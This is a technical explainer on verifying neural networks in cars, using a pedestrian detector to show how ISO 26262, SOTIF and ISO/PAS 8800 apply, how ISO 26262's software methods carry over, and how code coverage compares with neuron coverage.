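# Verifying neural networks in cars: structural coverage, fault injection, robustness testing and out-of-distribution detection

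## What the verification of car software assumes and what a trained network lacks

Many cars now use neural networks to find lane markings, read traffic signs and spot people in camera images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on many numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels people have given to example images. Programmers choose the network's layout and the examples, but nobody writes down the rule that separates a person from a lamp post. The car industry developed its safety methods for software that people write line by line to meet a written specification.

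One example is a pedestrian detector that can trigger emergency braking. A camera behind the windscreen delivers thirty images a second. For each image, a neural network outputs boxes around the people in view, each with a score between 0 and 1. A conventional program discards boxes that score below a threshold, say 0.5, tracks the others from image to image, and brakes when a person is in the car's path and the time to collision falls below a limit. The driver stays in charge and can brake or steer at any moment.

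### From hazard to test

Safety work on such a function starts with the vehicle and reaches the software late. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineers apply this definition through a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they list the events that could cause a crash and rate each one. The detector has two obvious hazards. The car may brake hard when the road ahead is clear and be hit by the vehicle behind, or it may fail to brake for a person.

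*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three scales used in the rating. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high), and controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), or into QM ("quality management"), which carries no special safety requirements. If none of the classes is zero, the result can be found by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

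Suppose the analysts rate needless full braking on a motorway S3, E4 and C2, with C2 chosen because the drivers behind can usually react. The numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C, the level that Abbaspour and colleagues also assign to some types of unintended braking. The analysts might rate the missed pedestrian S3, E2 because any one car rarely meets the situation, and C1 because an attentive driver brakes anyway. Those numbers add up to 6, which gives QM. These ratings are illustrative, but they show how a failure that kills a pedestrian can receive no ASIL.

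Engineers write a safety goal for each hazard that needs one, such as "the car shall not brake hard without an obstacle". They refine it into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). Development then follows the V-model, a plan drawn as the letter V. Developers work down the left arm, turning software requirements into an architecture, the architecture into unit designs, and the designs into code, and they check each step against the one above it. They then work up the right arm, testing the units, then the assembled software, then the whole against its safety requirements. The ASIL determines how rigorously they do all this. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262, each with a degree of recommendation that depends on the ASIL.

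Developers who follow this scheme do not have to measure how often their software fails, which matters a good deal for neural networks. The scheme assumes that a sufficiently rigorous process reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the evidence for safety is largely evidence that developers followed the process.

The V-model also separates two activities that everyday speech runs together. Verification is checking that a component meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements and the finished system are adequate for real use. A team can verify that the brakes engage within 300 milliseconds of a confirmed detection, and learn only from validation that 300 milliseconds is too slow for a child who runs out between parked cars. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, namely tuning a network on images held back from training,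 and the two senses cause regular confusion in mixed teams.)

### Three standards and three causes

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions. The scope text of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition, explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems. A detector that runs as built but misses a man in a dark coat at dusk has not malfunctioned in this sense.

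ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers that case. It addresses harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse and from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification has gaps or the system performs too poorly for the situation. It explicitly includes emergency intervention systems and excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

The two standards also filter hazards differently, which matters for hazards like the missed pedestrian. Under SOTIF, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain, a hazard needs further assessment whenever its severity and controllability classes are both above zero, however rare the exposure. Their example is a hands-off driving function that switches on outside the conditions it was designed for. The functional safety analysis rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible, while the SOTIF analysis rated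 it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so it needed further assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, assumed for the example that the remaining risk was too high, so the case is not evidence of how often such harm occurs. It does show that a QM label is no reason to exempt a perception network from safety work.

Neither standard gave developers much help with the network itself. Salay and Czarnecki found that the 2018 draft of SOTIF gave guidance on hazard analysis and on testing whole vehicles, but had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is meant to fill that gap. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI components and extends SOTIF for their insufficiencies, but leaves hazard analysis to the two older standards. In the introduction, ISO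 acknowledges that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements on product or process. The document instead concentrates on how a developer should build a safety argument for a particular project.

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 names three causes of unsafe behaviour, and all three can produce the same accident:

- An **output insufficiency** is a wrong or poor output from a model that runs exactly as built. The network gives the man in the dark coat a score of 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, and every multiplication on the way was correct.
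- A **systematic error** comes from a fault that someone built in during development and that recurs whenever its conditions recur. A programmer mixes up width and height when converting box coordinates, and people near the edge of the image appear to stand outside the car's path.
- A **random hardware error** arises by chance in the electronics. A particle strike flips one bit in memory, a weight of 0.02 becomes an enormous number, and the scores turn to nonsense until the memory reloads.

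Testing the network on ten thousand photographs on an office computer will reveal many output insufficiencies. It will miss the coordinate bug if that bug is only in the vehicle's version of the code, and it is very unlikely to show what a flipped bit would do. A verification method therefore provides evidence only about the causes of failure it can detect. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) limits a worked example on traffic-sign detection to functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work, under ISO 26262, handles random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform.

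The distinction is less clear in practice. If an annotator forgets to label people in wheelchairs, that is a development mistake, yet the result looks like an output insufficiency. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, therefore also use the term "systematic faults" for AI design, meaning subtle flaws that appear only under particular conditions.

All three standards are under revision. The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, published in December 2018, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines its vocabulary. Drafts of the next edition are going to national standards bodies for a vote. The twelve-week ballots on Part 8 and on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* have a start date of 14 October 2026. SOTIF is still in its first edition, published in June 2022. ISO marked it for revision in October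 2025 and began studying a working draft in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the least settled of the three. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is lighter than a full International Standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publication. On 7 October 2026 the committee registered the first projects in a series of full standards to be called ISO 8800, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Their provisional scope uses the term "AI errors" where the 2024 text lists the three causes, so the vocabulary may change. The project list of DIN, the German standards body, also includes a technical report on measurement, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, begun in June 2026.

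### Code, weights and chip

To test "the network", a developer has to test three separate things: the inference code, the weights and the chip. The inference code is an ordinary program that loads an image, multiplies and adds in a fixed order, and returns bounding boxes. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The chip is the processor and memory that do the arithmetic in the car.

If someone replaced the detector's weights with those of a traffic-sign reader that has the same layout, the code would be identical and every test of its arithmetic would still pass, but the car would no longer brake for people. A faulty image-resizing routine can also make a detector with excellent weights useless.

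| | Complete specification? | Can people read it? | Typical cause of unsafe behaviour | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Yes: the arithmetic has an exact definition | Yes | Systematic error | ISO 26262 |
| Trained weights | No | No | Output insufficiency | ISO/PAS 8800, with SOTIF |
| Chip | Yes | Yes, as a circuit design | Random hardware error | ISO 26262 |

The last column follows Skoglund and colleagues, who assign the trained model and its weights to ISO/PAS 8800. They leave conventional components, such as a pre-processing step, under ISO 26262, even when they are part of the AI system. Most of the difficulty comes from the two "no" entries.

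### What is a pedestrian?

The left arm of the V-model assumes that developers can state completely what a component must do. They can do so for the braking logic, where the rule "If a confirmed person is in the path and the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds, request full braking" determines the correct response to every combination of inputs, including ones no one has tried.

Nobody has a sentence like that for the network. Salay and Czarnecki take the central question from an earlier paper by Spanfelner and colleagues: what is the specification for recognising a pedestrian? "A person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users and children in pushchairs, and it does not settle whether to count a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van, or a life-size figure on a bus advertisement. Even a perfect definition in English would need translating into pixels, and the number of possible colour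 images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has about fifteen million digits. Salay and Czarnecki argue that human categories of this kind can only partly be defined by rules and also need examples, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task.

The labelled training images cannot serve as the specification. A specification commits the developer to something about every input, whereas a training set gives answers only for a finite list of images, which may not represent what the car will meet. Agreement with those images also proves little, because training adjusts the weights to produce it. Salay and Czarnecki note that, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, the network is correct by construction on the training images. It may have learned accidental details of them, such as the look of one particular test town, and road conditions may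 drift away from the images over the years.

Dangerous cases are often rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road, a detector can miss every such person and still be right on 99.99% of the images.

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in terms of assumptions. A conventional design document states the conditions under which the software will work. For a trained network, those assumptions are implicit in the architecture and training data, and the assumptions about where the system may operate are implicit in the test data. Someone has to make them explicit before anyone can check them.

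Developers can still write a partial specification, a property that every correct output must satisfy. For example, no pedestrian is nine metres tall, and a person visible in one image does not vanish in the next and return in the one after. Salay and Czarnecki consider rethinking specifications along these lines the most promising approach. Testers can use such properties to catch absurd outputs, but not to determine whether a grey shape by the kerb is a person.

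### Weights that nobody can read

The V-model also assumes that a competent colleague can read the implementation. Reviewers of conventional code read through it and ask why a branch exists. Such a review would be especially valuable for the detector because, as Salay and Czarnecki observe, everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians and could spot bad logic without a specification to compare it with. Some trained models can be reviewed this way. For example, a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) for weather forecasting may have a node called "precipitation type". But a neural network has millions of weights, none of which a reviewer could identify as standing for "leg" or "shadow".

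An unreadable implementation hampers automatic analysis as well as manual review, because engineers need to understand the implementation to interpret the tools' results. Formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, cannot show that a network "detects pedestrians", because that requirement has no formal statement to prove. But researchers had already begun to check narrower, precisely stated properties of neural networks when Salay and Czarnecki surveyed the field. Skoglund and colleagues' claim that formal methods cannot determine whether such a model fulfils its safety requirements is therefore too strong as a general rule. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the verification methods in ISO 26262 become unusable when there is no specification, and about three quarters when people cannot read the implementation.

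### What it means to pass

In conventional software, a failed safety test points to a bug, which developers find and correct before running the test again. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one photograph may contain no faulty line of code, and every realistic detector misses some pedestrians. The requirement therefore has to set a maximum miss rate instead of rejecting the detector for a single miss.

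Hawkins gives an example for stop signs, in which the component must detect a sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in a little under six seconds, or about 170 frames at thirty a second, so an average approach may include eight or nine misses. If misses were independent, the probability of nine in a row from any given frame would be about one in 500 billion, and the tracking software could bridge the gaps. But successive frames show nearly the same picture, and whatever hides a sign in one tends to hide it in the next. As worded, the requirement would also be met by a detector that detected nineteen of twenty signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth. Under the same requirement for pedestrians, a detector could pass while missing one person in twenty throughout the car's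 approach. Hawkins treats such requirements as a first version, which developers may have to refine as testing exposes weaknesses.

Passing a test also becomes a question of statistical confidence. If a detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians, the probability that it misses none in *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases without a miss; for 0.01%, about 30,000. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble real traffic within the operational design domain (the set of conditions for which the function is designed), so 30,000 frames from one sunny afternoon would not meet either requirement.

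Repairing a trained network also differs from repairing conventional software. Engineers usually respond to a cluster of misses by adding similar images and training again. This can change every weight, including those behind cases the detector used to get right, even though the inference code may stay the same. Ullrich and colleagues point out that when a car maker fine-tunes a supplier's validated network for its own task, the earlier validation becomes obsolete.

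## Which ISO 26262 software methods apply to a neural network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and much of it consists of tables that each list methods for one step of the V-model. Each method has a symbol for every ASIL: "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. A team writing braking logic can work directly from the column for its ASIL, but a team with a trained network first has to determine which methods make sense for it.

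### Two audits of the tables

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 techniques in the standard's software tables. Of these, 34 apply to software units, the smallest pieces that developers design and test separately, and 41 apply to the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that machine learning is used only inside units and that ordinary programming connects them, so they needed to assess only the 34 unit techniques.

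Salay and colleagues gave each unit-level technique one of three labels. "Ok" means that developers can use the technique unchanged, as with error guessing, where testers use experience to choose inputs likely to cause failures. Most techniques with this label treat the unit as a black box. "Adapt" covers techniques that need changes, such as the walk-through, in which an author leads colleagues through the code. "N/A" covers techniques tied to source code, such as the rule against using one variable name for two things. They labeled about 40% of the 34 techniques N/A.

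That 40% is less worrying than it sounds, because most of it is probably design rules for source code, such as limits on pointers and a ban on recursion, which account for ten of the 34. The result for the "++" techniques is more worrying. Many of them carry over unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so developers have the fewest ready-made techniques where the risk is highest.

Because of its assumption about units, Salay and colleagues' count of usable techniques does not cover "end-to-end" designs, in which some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no units in the standard's sense, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging these designs in ISO 26262.

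Salay and Czarnecki extended the audit in 2018, this time with 83 methods. The eight extra ones may be the coding guidelines, a table with exactly eight entries, since the unit-level count is still 34. They scored the two obstacles from the previous section, the missing specification and the unreadable implementation, separately. For an ASIL *a*, the score is

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) ÷ Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

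where both sums run over all methods *m* of one type. *R* is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. *C* is 1 if the method remains usable despite the obstacle and 0 if it does not. The published figure is the average over the four ASILs.

The standard's table on error handling shows how the weighting works. At ASIL D, two of its four methods are rated "++" and two are rated "+", so the weights add up to 6. If an obstacle ruled out only independent parallel redundancy, a "++" method, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. At ASIL C, the same method is rated only "+" and the weights add up to 5, so the score would be 4/5, or 0.80.

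Salay and Czarnecki obtained these scores, with "verification" here meaning mainly reviews, analyses and proofs, as distinct from tests that run the software:

| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 applies to a component with a full specification, which the pedestrian detector lacks. The detector's weights are also unreadable. Salay and Czarnecki did not score a component with both obstacles, but their figures set limits for it. If every method that is usable against each obstacle alone is also usable against both together, the share for testing is between 0.49 and 0.52. The missing specification lowers the share by 0.48, and the unreadable weights lower it by at most another 0.03. For verification, the share is between 0 and 0.26.

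None of these scores measures how many dangerous faults the remaining methods would find. Each method counts as either usable or not, and a method that finds many faults weighs the same as one that finds few if both have the same symbol. The scores also depend on how the standard divides its tables. For example, walk-through and inspection are similar but count as two methods.

Both audits used the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. The second edition combines the separate tables for reviewing and testing units into one table on unit verification. It also adds pair programming and replaces "semantic code analysis" with static analysis by abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on the values a program's variables can take. These changes concern conventional code. They would change the scores a little, but they would not make a neural network's weights easier for a reviewer to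 interpret.

### The methods one by one

The table below summarises the 2018 verdicts on applying the main unit-level methods to the trained network. Every method in the table applies to the inference code in the usual way.

| Method | Verdict for the trained network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | Applies in part | Testers can check only what the partial specification covers |
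| Interface test | Applies | Input and output formats have exact definitions |
| Resource-usage test | Applies | Time and memory are measurable whatever the weights mean |
| Equivalence classes, boundary values | Apply, given a partial specification | Testers choose inputs without looking inside |
| Back-to-back comparison | Does not apply | No executable design exists to compare with the code (a likely reason, not a stated one) |
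| Walk-through, inspection | Need a readable model | People carry them out by reading |
| Static code analysis | Needs adapting | Property checks on the trained model take its place |
| Formal verification | Applies in part | A proof needs a formally stated property |
| Coding and design rules | Do not apply directly | Weights contain no variables, pointers or jumps |

Fault injection and structural coverage need more explanation than fits in a table row. Testers can inject faults into a neural network by altering its weights. Researchers have also proposed counterparts for networks to structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests execute.

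Requirements-based tests can go only as far as the partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki define a specification as a pair of conditions: whenever an input *I* satisfies the precondition, the input and the output *F*(*I*) together must satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification leaves exactly one permitted output for each permitted input, while a partial one may leave several. Suppose a network answers yes or no to the question of whether an object is a pedestrian. "Less than eight feet tall" is then a useful necessary condition, because a "yes" for anything taller is almost certainly wrong, and a test program that knows the object's height can catch it without a human label. (The 2017 audit put the limit at nine feet, so someone has to choose even this number.)

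A sufficient condition for being a pedestrian would catch the more dangerous error, in which the network answers "no" for a real person. Salay and Czarnecki's example is an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. To apply it, a test program would have to find the legs, and "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem. Developers can get around it by writing the condition as a jointed wire-frame figure that software fits to the image, but they still have to train part of the model from examples.

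Salay and Czarnecki conclude from the unit-testing requirements of ISO 26262 that every failure on the test set is serious, whatever the ASIL. They would also require an analysis of why each test passed or failed. For example, a detector might find a woman in a test image only because it has learned to associate zebra crossings with people, and it would then miss her on a road without one.

Interface and resource tests are easy to apply to a neural network. An interface test can check that the camera delivers images in the size and colour order the network requires, since swapping red and blue would worsen detections without producing an error message. A resource test can check that each result arrives within the 33 milliseconds between images. A typical image network has more predictable timing than many conventional programs because it does the same arithmetic for every image. The program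 that merges overlapping boxes afterwards has less predictable timing, so the test should include images of a crowded pavement.

Equivalence classes are groups of inputs that testers expect a program to treat alike, so that a few samples can represent the whole group. For the braking rule with its limit of 1.2 seconds, one class lies below the limit and one above it, and boundary tests try 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21 seconds. Testers can divide pedestrian images in a similar way, for example by distance, lighting and posture. Salay and Czarnecki use such classes to set requirements for both training and test data, with more examples where the risk is higher. However, testers know where the braking program's behaviour changes because the program contains the 1.2 second limit, whereas a network's behaviour need not change at the boundaries they chose. Ten correct results for "adult, dusk, 30 metres"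 are therefore weaker evidence about an eleventh image in that class than ten correct results would be for the braking rule.

The methods that depend on reading or analysing the implementation need substitutes. Data-flow analysis can still trace how numbers move between layers, but it reveals little about what the network has learned. Static analysis normally looks for faults such as reads beyond the end of a list. Salay and Czarnecki suggest checking properties of the trained model instead, using a solver to search for inputs that violate them.

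For coding rules, Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard require accepted ways of making an implementation clear, instead of naming particular rules. The rule about variable names, for example, is meant to keep reviewers from getting confused and overlooking bugs. Under this change, developers of trained models could look for their own ways to meet the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki turned this into a proposed requirement to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job. They also proposed first checking whether the job needs machine learning at all. Developers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it with radar or other sensors, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a trained model. A car that only has to avoid hitting things may need only obstacle detection.

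The standard's methods apply better at the architecture level, because most methods for detecting and handling errors work around a component regardless of its contents. Range checks apply unchanged. Plausibility checks can cover only what the partial specification covers. Developers can also run two detectors in parallel, preferably of different types and trained on different images, and treat disagreement as a warning. Salay and Czarnecki describe a fallback in which, when the detector has low confidence, a simple program treats every object under eight feet as a pedestrian, which causes false alarms but few misses.

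### Back-to-back comparison and the smaller copy in the car

The verdict on back-to-back comparison is the least convincing in the table. In model-based development, engineers build an executable design of a function, such as a block diagram of a controller, and a tool generates code from it. They then run the design and the code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The "model" in the method's name is this executable design. A trained network has no such design, which would explain why Salay and Czarnecki rule the method out.

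But the network that runs in the car usually differs slightly from the one engineers trained. Training typically uses 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, while many vehicle chips run faster and use less power with 8-bit whole numbers. Engineers therefore quantise the network by rounding its numbers to a coarser scale. In a simple scheme with step size *s*, each weight *w* becomes the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*), and the chip treats it as *s* · *q*. If the largest weight is 0.635 and *q* can run from −127 to 127, *s* is 0.005. A weight of 0.0213 then becomes 4, which stands for 0.020. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, but an output depends on many weights, and the small changes may together lower a distant pedestrian's detection score from 0.52 to 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5.

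This gives engineers two executable versions of the same function, which back-to-back testing requires. They can first compare the original network with a simulation of the quantised one on an office computer, which isolates the effect of rounding. Then they can compare the simulation with the real chip. If the simulation reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, any difference at this stage points to a fault in the conversion tool, the inference code or the hardware.

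The comparison can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose the original misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians and the quantised copy misses 510, so the miss rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%. A case-by-case comparison might show that the copy finds 80 people the original missed and misses 90 the original found. If most of those 90 are children far from the car, the team has a problem that the miss rates don't show. Engineers can also run the comparison on unlabelled video, because the original's outputs serve as the expected answers.

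Agreement in a back-to-back comparison is good evidence against conversion errors, but it provides almost no evidence about output insufficiencies that both versions share. If the original misses a man in a dark coat, a faithful copy will too, and the test will pass. The tester also has to set a tolerance, because rounded numbers will rarely match exactly, and a sensible tolerance for box positions may be too loose for a score close to the threshold.

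Under ISO 26262, a team that tests a unit outside its target environment must analyse the differences between the two environments and plan further tests on the target. Salay and Czarnecki consider this requirement even more important for machine learning than for programmed software. An annex to the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) has a section on the target execution environment, with entries on optimising parameters and on "analysis for differences".

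### What engineers said in the early studies

University researchers did the audits, while two small Swedish studies from the same years asked practitioners what they thought of the tables. In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) sent two functional safety experts a list of the techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D, including 27 of the 34 at unit level. They collected written answers and then interviewed each expert. According to Henriksson and colleagues' reading of the 2017 audit, seven of the 27 needed adapting, including back-to-back comparison. Salay and Czarnecki's later verdict of "not applicable" is therefore stricter than the 2017 one.

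The two experts agreed on three changes. They would apply requirements to the network's architecture and training instead of the finished network, so that an inspection would cover the training tools and the design of the layers. They would pay more attention to sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They also wanted more carefully designed test cases, with ways to detect when a model is uncertain or outside its training domain. These proposals are sensible, but two interviews, of 48 and 30 minutes, cannot establish what the industry thought.

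*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) drew on six workshops with companies in the Swedish car industry, where the example was a camera that detects animals. The participants left unsure whether a neural network should count as one software unit, how much test coverage is enough for it, and whether engineers could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure and use the failure rates that ISO 26262 permits for hardware.

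Treating a network's errors like random hardware failures is attractive because it would replace "no failures" with a number. Part 5 of the standard gives a target for ASIL C of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in ten million hours. At thirty images a second, that is about a trillion images, far more than anyone can label. A more basic problem is that a detector's errors depend on what the camera sees, unlike random hardware failures. A detector that misses a wheelchair user today will probably miss her again tomorrow in the same light, so her risk is much higher than the average rate.

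Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, 20 of them in the car industry. Twenty-nine reported that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine-learning features, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. Simulated test cases were the most popular remedy among respondents, while formal proofs, control theory and probabilistic methods were more common in the research papers they reviewed. The survey recruited people through the project's own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so it shows little more than what these practitioners thought that summer. Borg and colleagues concluded that the gap called for new standards instead of small updates to ISO 26262, whereas Salay and Czarnecki had tried to show that developers could keep most of the standard's structure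 and amend it.

### What the newer documents recommend

ISO/PAS 8800 is a compromise between those positions, a separate document that reuses parts of the old standard. One annex of the August 2024 draft goes through the 2018 edition of Part 6 and adapts it for machine learning, much as the two audits did for the first edition. Another covers how to identify the software units in a system based on neural networks, an open question in the Swedish workshops. Both annexes are informative, so they contain no binding requirements.

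The draft's main chapter on verification and validation covers, in order, tests of the AI component, integration into the AI system, the choice between virtual and physical tests, evaluation of safety-related performance, and validation of the whole AI system. A separate chapter covers the data, which have their own cycle of requirements, design, verification and validation. This goes well beyond Part 6 of ISO 26262, whose tables were written for programs and have no entry for image datasets.

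ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI in all industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that developers can handle with existing safety standards. Class II is technology for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that would provide the required properties. Class III is technology for which they cannot identify such methods. The pedestrian detector clearly falls outside Class I, and whether it belongs in Class II or Class III depends on how far the additional methods can be trusted. ISO chose not to use these classes explicitly in the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, but it adopted some of the report's guidance on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, and redundant architectures.

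Developers will not find a new version of the old tables. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) criticise the draft for not connecting machine-learning methods to ASILs. Engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc complain more broadly in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) that the standards they reviewed call for safe machine learning without prescribing specific techniques to achieve it. Many candidate techniques exist. Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, had already matched techniques from the research literature to each major phase of the V-model.

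With a table of recommended methods, suppliers would know what to deliver, and assessors could compare projects without studying a new argument each time. But a "++" is only useful if engineers know that the method finds dangerous faults. They had decades of experience with branch coverage and code inspection when they wrote the tables for conventional software, and they have far less with methods for neural networks. A premature table could lead teams to collect evidence that satisfies an assessor but reveals little about the network. ISO's preference for a project-specific safety argument is therefore reasonable for now, although it makes more work for assessors, who have to judge each argument on its merits.

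Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke have nevertheless proposed a table-like scheme. Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, so the proposal comes partly from people who have to apply the standards. The scheme adds phases for data preparation, model training and deployment to the ISO 26262 life cycle. For each phase, it lists desired properties, such as robustness and interpretability, and methods to achieve them. The three assessed these methods with a framework inspired by IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. The scheme is limited to ASIL A and B, so it would not cover needless full braking on a motorway, which was rated ASIL C in the previous section's example.

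## Structural coverage of programs and of neural networks

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal elements that a set of tests exercises. If the tests for the braking logic never execute a line, they provide no evidence about it, however many pass. ISO 26262 lists three coverage measures for software units. The counterparts for neural networks, which date from 2017 onwards, count neurons instead of lines.

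### Statements, branches and conditions

The braking rule is a single decision in the code. It requests full braking if a confirmed person is in the path (*A*) and the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds (*B*).

**Statement coverage** is the share of statements that the tests execute. A single test in which *A* and *B* are both true executes the decision and the braking request, so it achieves 100% statement coverage. But it doesn't check whether the car brakes when it shouldn't.

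**Branch coverage** is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so the team needs a second test in which the decision is false. If *A* and *B* are both false in that test, branch coverage reaches 100%. But the code would still pass both tests if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", an error that would make the car brake hard for a person 100 metres ahead.

**Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** would expose that mistake. For each condition, it requires two tests in which only that condition differs and the decision differs as well. To show the effect of *A*, the tester has to keep *B* true, because the decision is false whenever *B* is false. That gives the pair (true, true) and (false, true). By the same reasoning, *B* needs (true, true) and (true, false). The pairs have one test in common, so three are enough:

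| *A*: person in path | *B*: under 1.2 seconds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | brake |
| false | true | do not brake |
| true | false | do not brake |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* independent conditions, while testing all combinations requires 2ⁿ. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example ((*a* > 3) or (*b* = 0)) and (*c* ≠ 4), which has three conditions. Two tests are enough to make each condition and the whole decision true in one test and false in the other, but MC/DC requires four.

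The recommendations in ISO 26262 rise with the ASIL:

| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Developers measure coverage under the standard to judge whether the test cases are complete and to show that the unit has no unintended functionality. Both uses depend on tests that come from the requirements. Suppose the team has tested every requirement for the braking logic and the coverage tool still reports a branch that never ran. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may be one that should not exist, for example because someone added it for a day at the test track to switch braking off below 10 km/h. An engineer reads the branch to find out which. Writing a test just to make the branch run would raise the coverage percentage and hide the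 problem.

### Why full code coverage leaves the weights untested

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum *u* through an activation function. The most common one is ReLU(*u*) = max(0, *u*), which replaces negative sums with zero. The inference code loops over the neurons of a layer and reads the weights as data. The same lines therefore run for a photograph of an empty road as for one of a crowded crossing, and they would run even if the weights were random. Even if a programmer wrote the ReLU as a branch, it would run thousands of times for each image, and almost any image would produce both outcomes.

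*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared line coverage with neuron coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. Ten randomly chosen test inputs gave 100% line coverage on every network. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold, never exceeded 34%. It was 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% on the three driving networks, which predict a steering angle from a windscreen camera.

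Those percentages are low in large part because of how Pei and colleagues measured them. Where layers had different output ranges, they rescaled the outputs so that the least active neuron in a layer had the value 0 and the most active had 1. They counted a neuron as covered only if its value was above 0.75. In a layer with one very active neuron, few others can exceed that threshold. The 100% figure applies only to the Python code for training and testing the networks, whereas TensorFlow, the underlying library, does most of the arithmetic in compiled code.

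In a car, that library is one place where code coverage is still useful. An 8-bit version needs a line that clips results too large for the number format, and that line goes untested if no test produces such a result. Pre-processing code may have a separate branch for a camera that delivers a different image size. In post-processing, the code that trims a bounding box at the image edge runs only if a test includes a person there. Developers can apply all three measures to this code as the standard intends.

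### Neuron coverage

Let *T* be the set of test inputs, *N* the set of neurons, and out(*n*, *x*) the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. With bars for "number of", neuron coverage at threshold *t* is

NC(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| ÷ |*N*|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where the text and the experiments require "at least one".)

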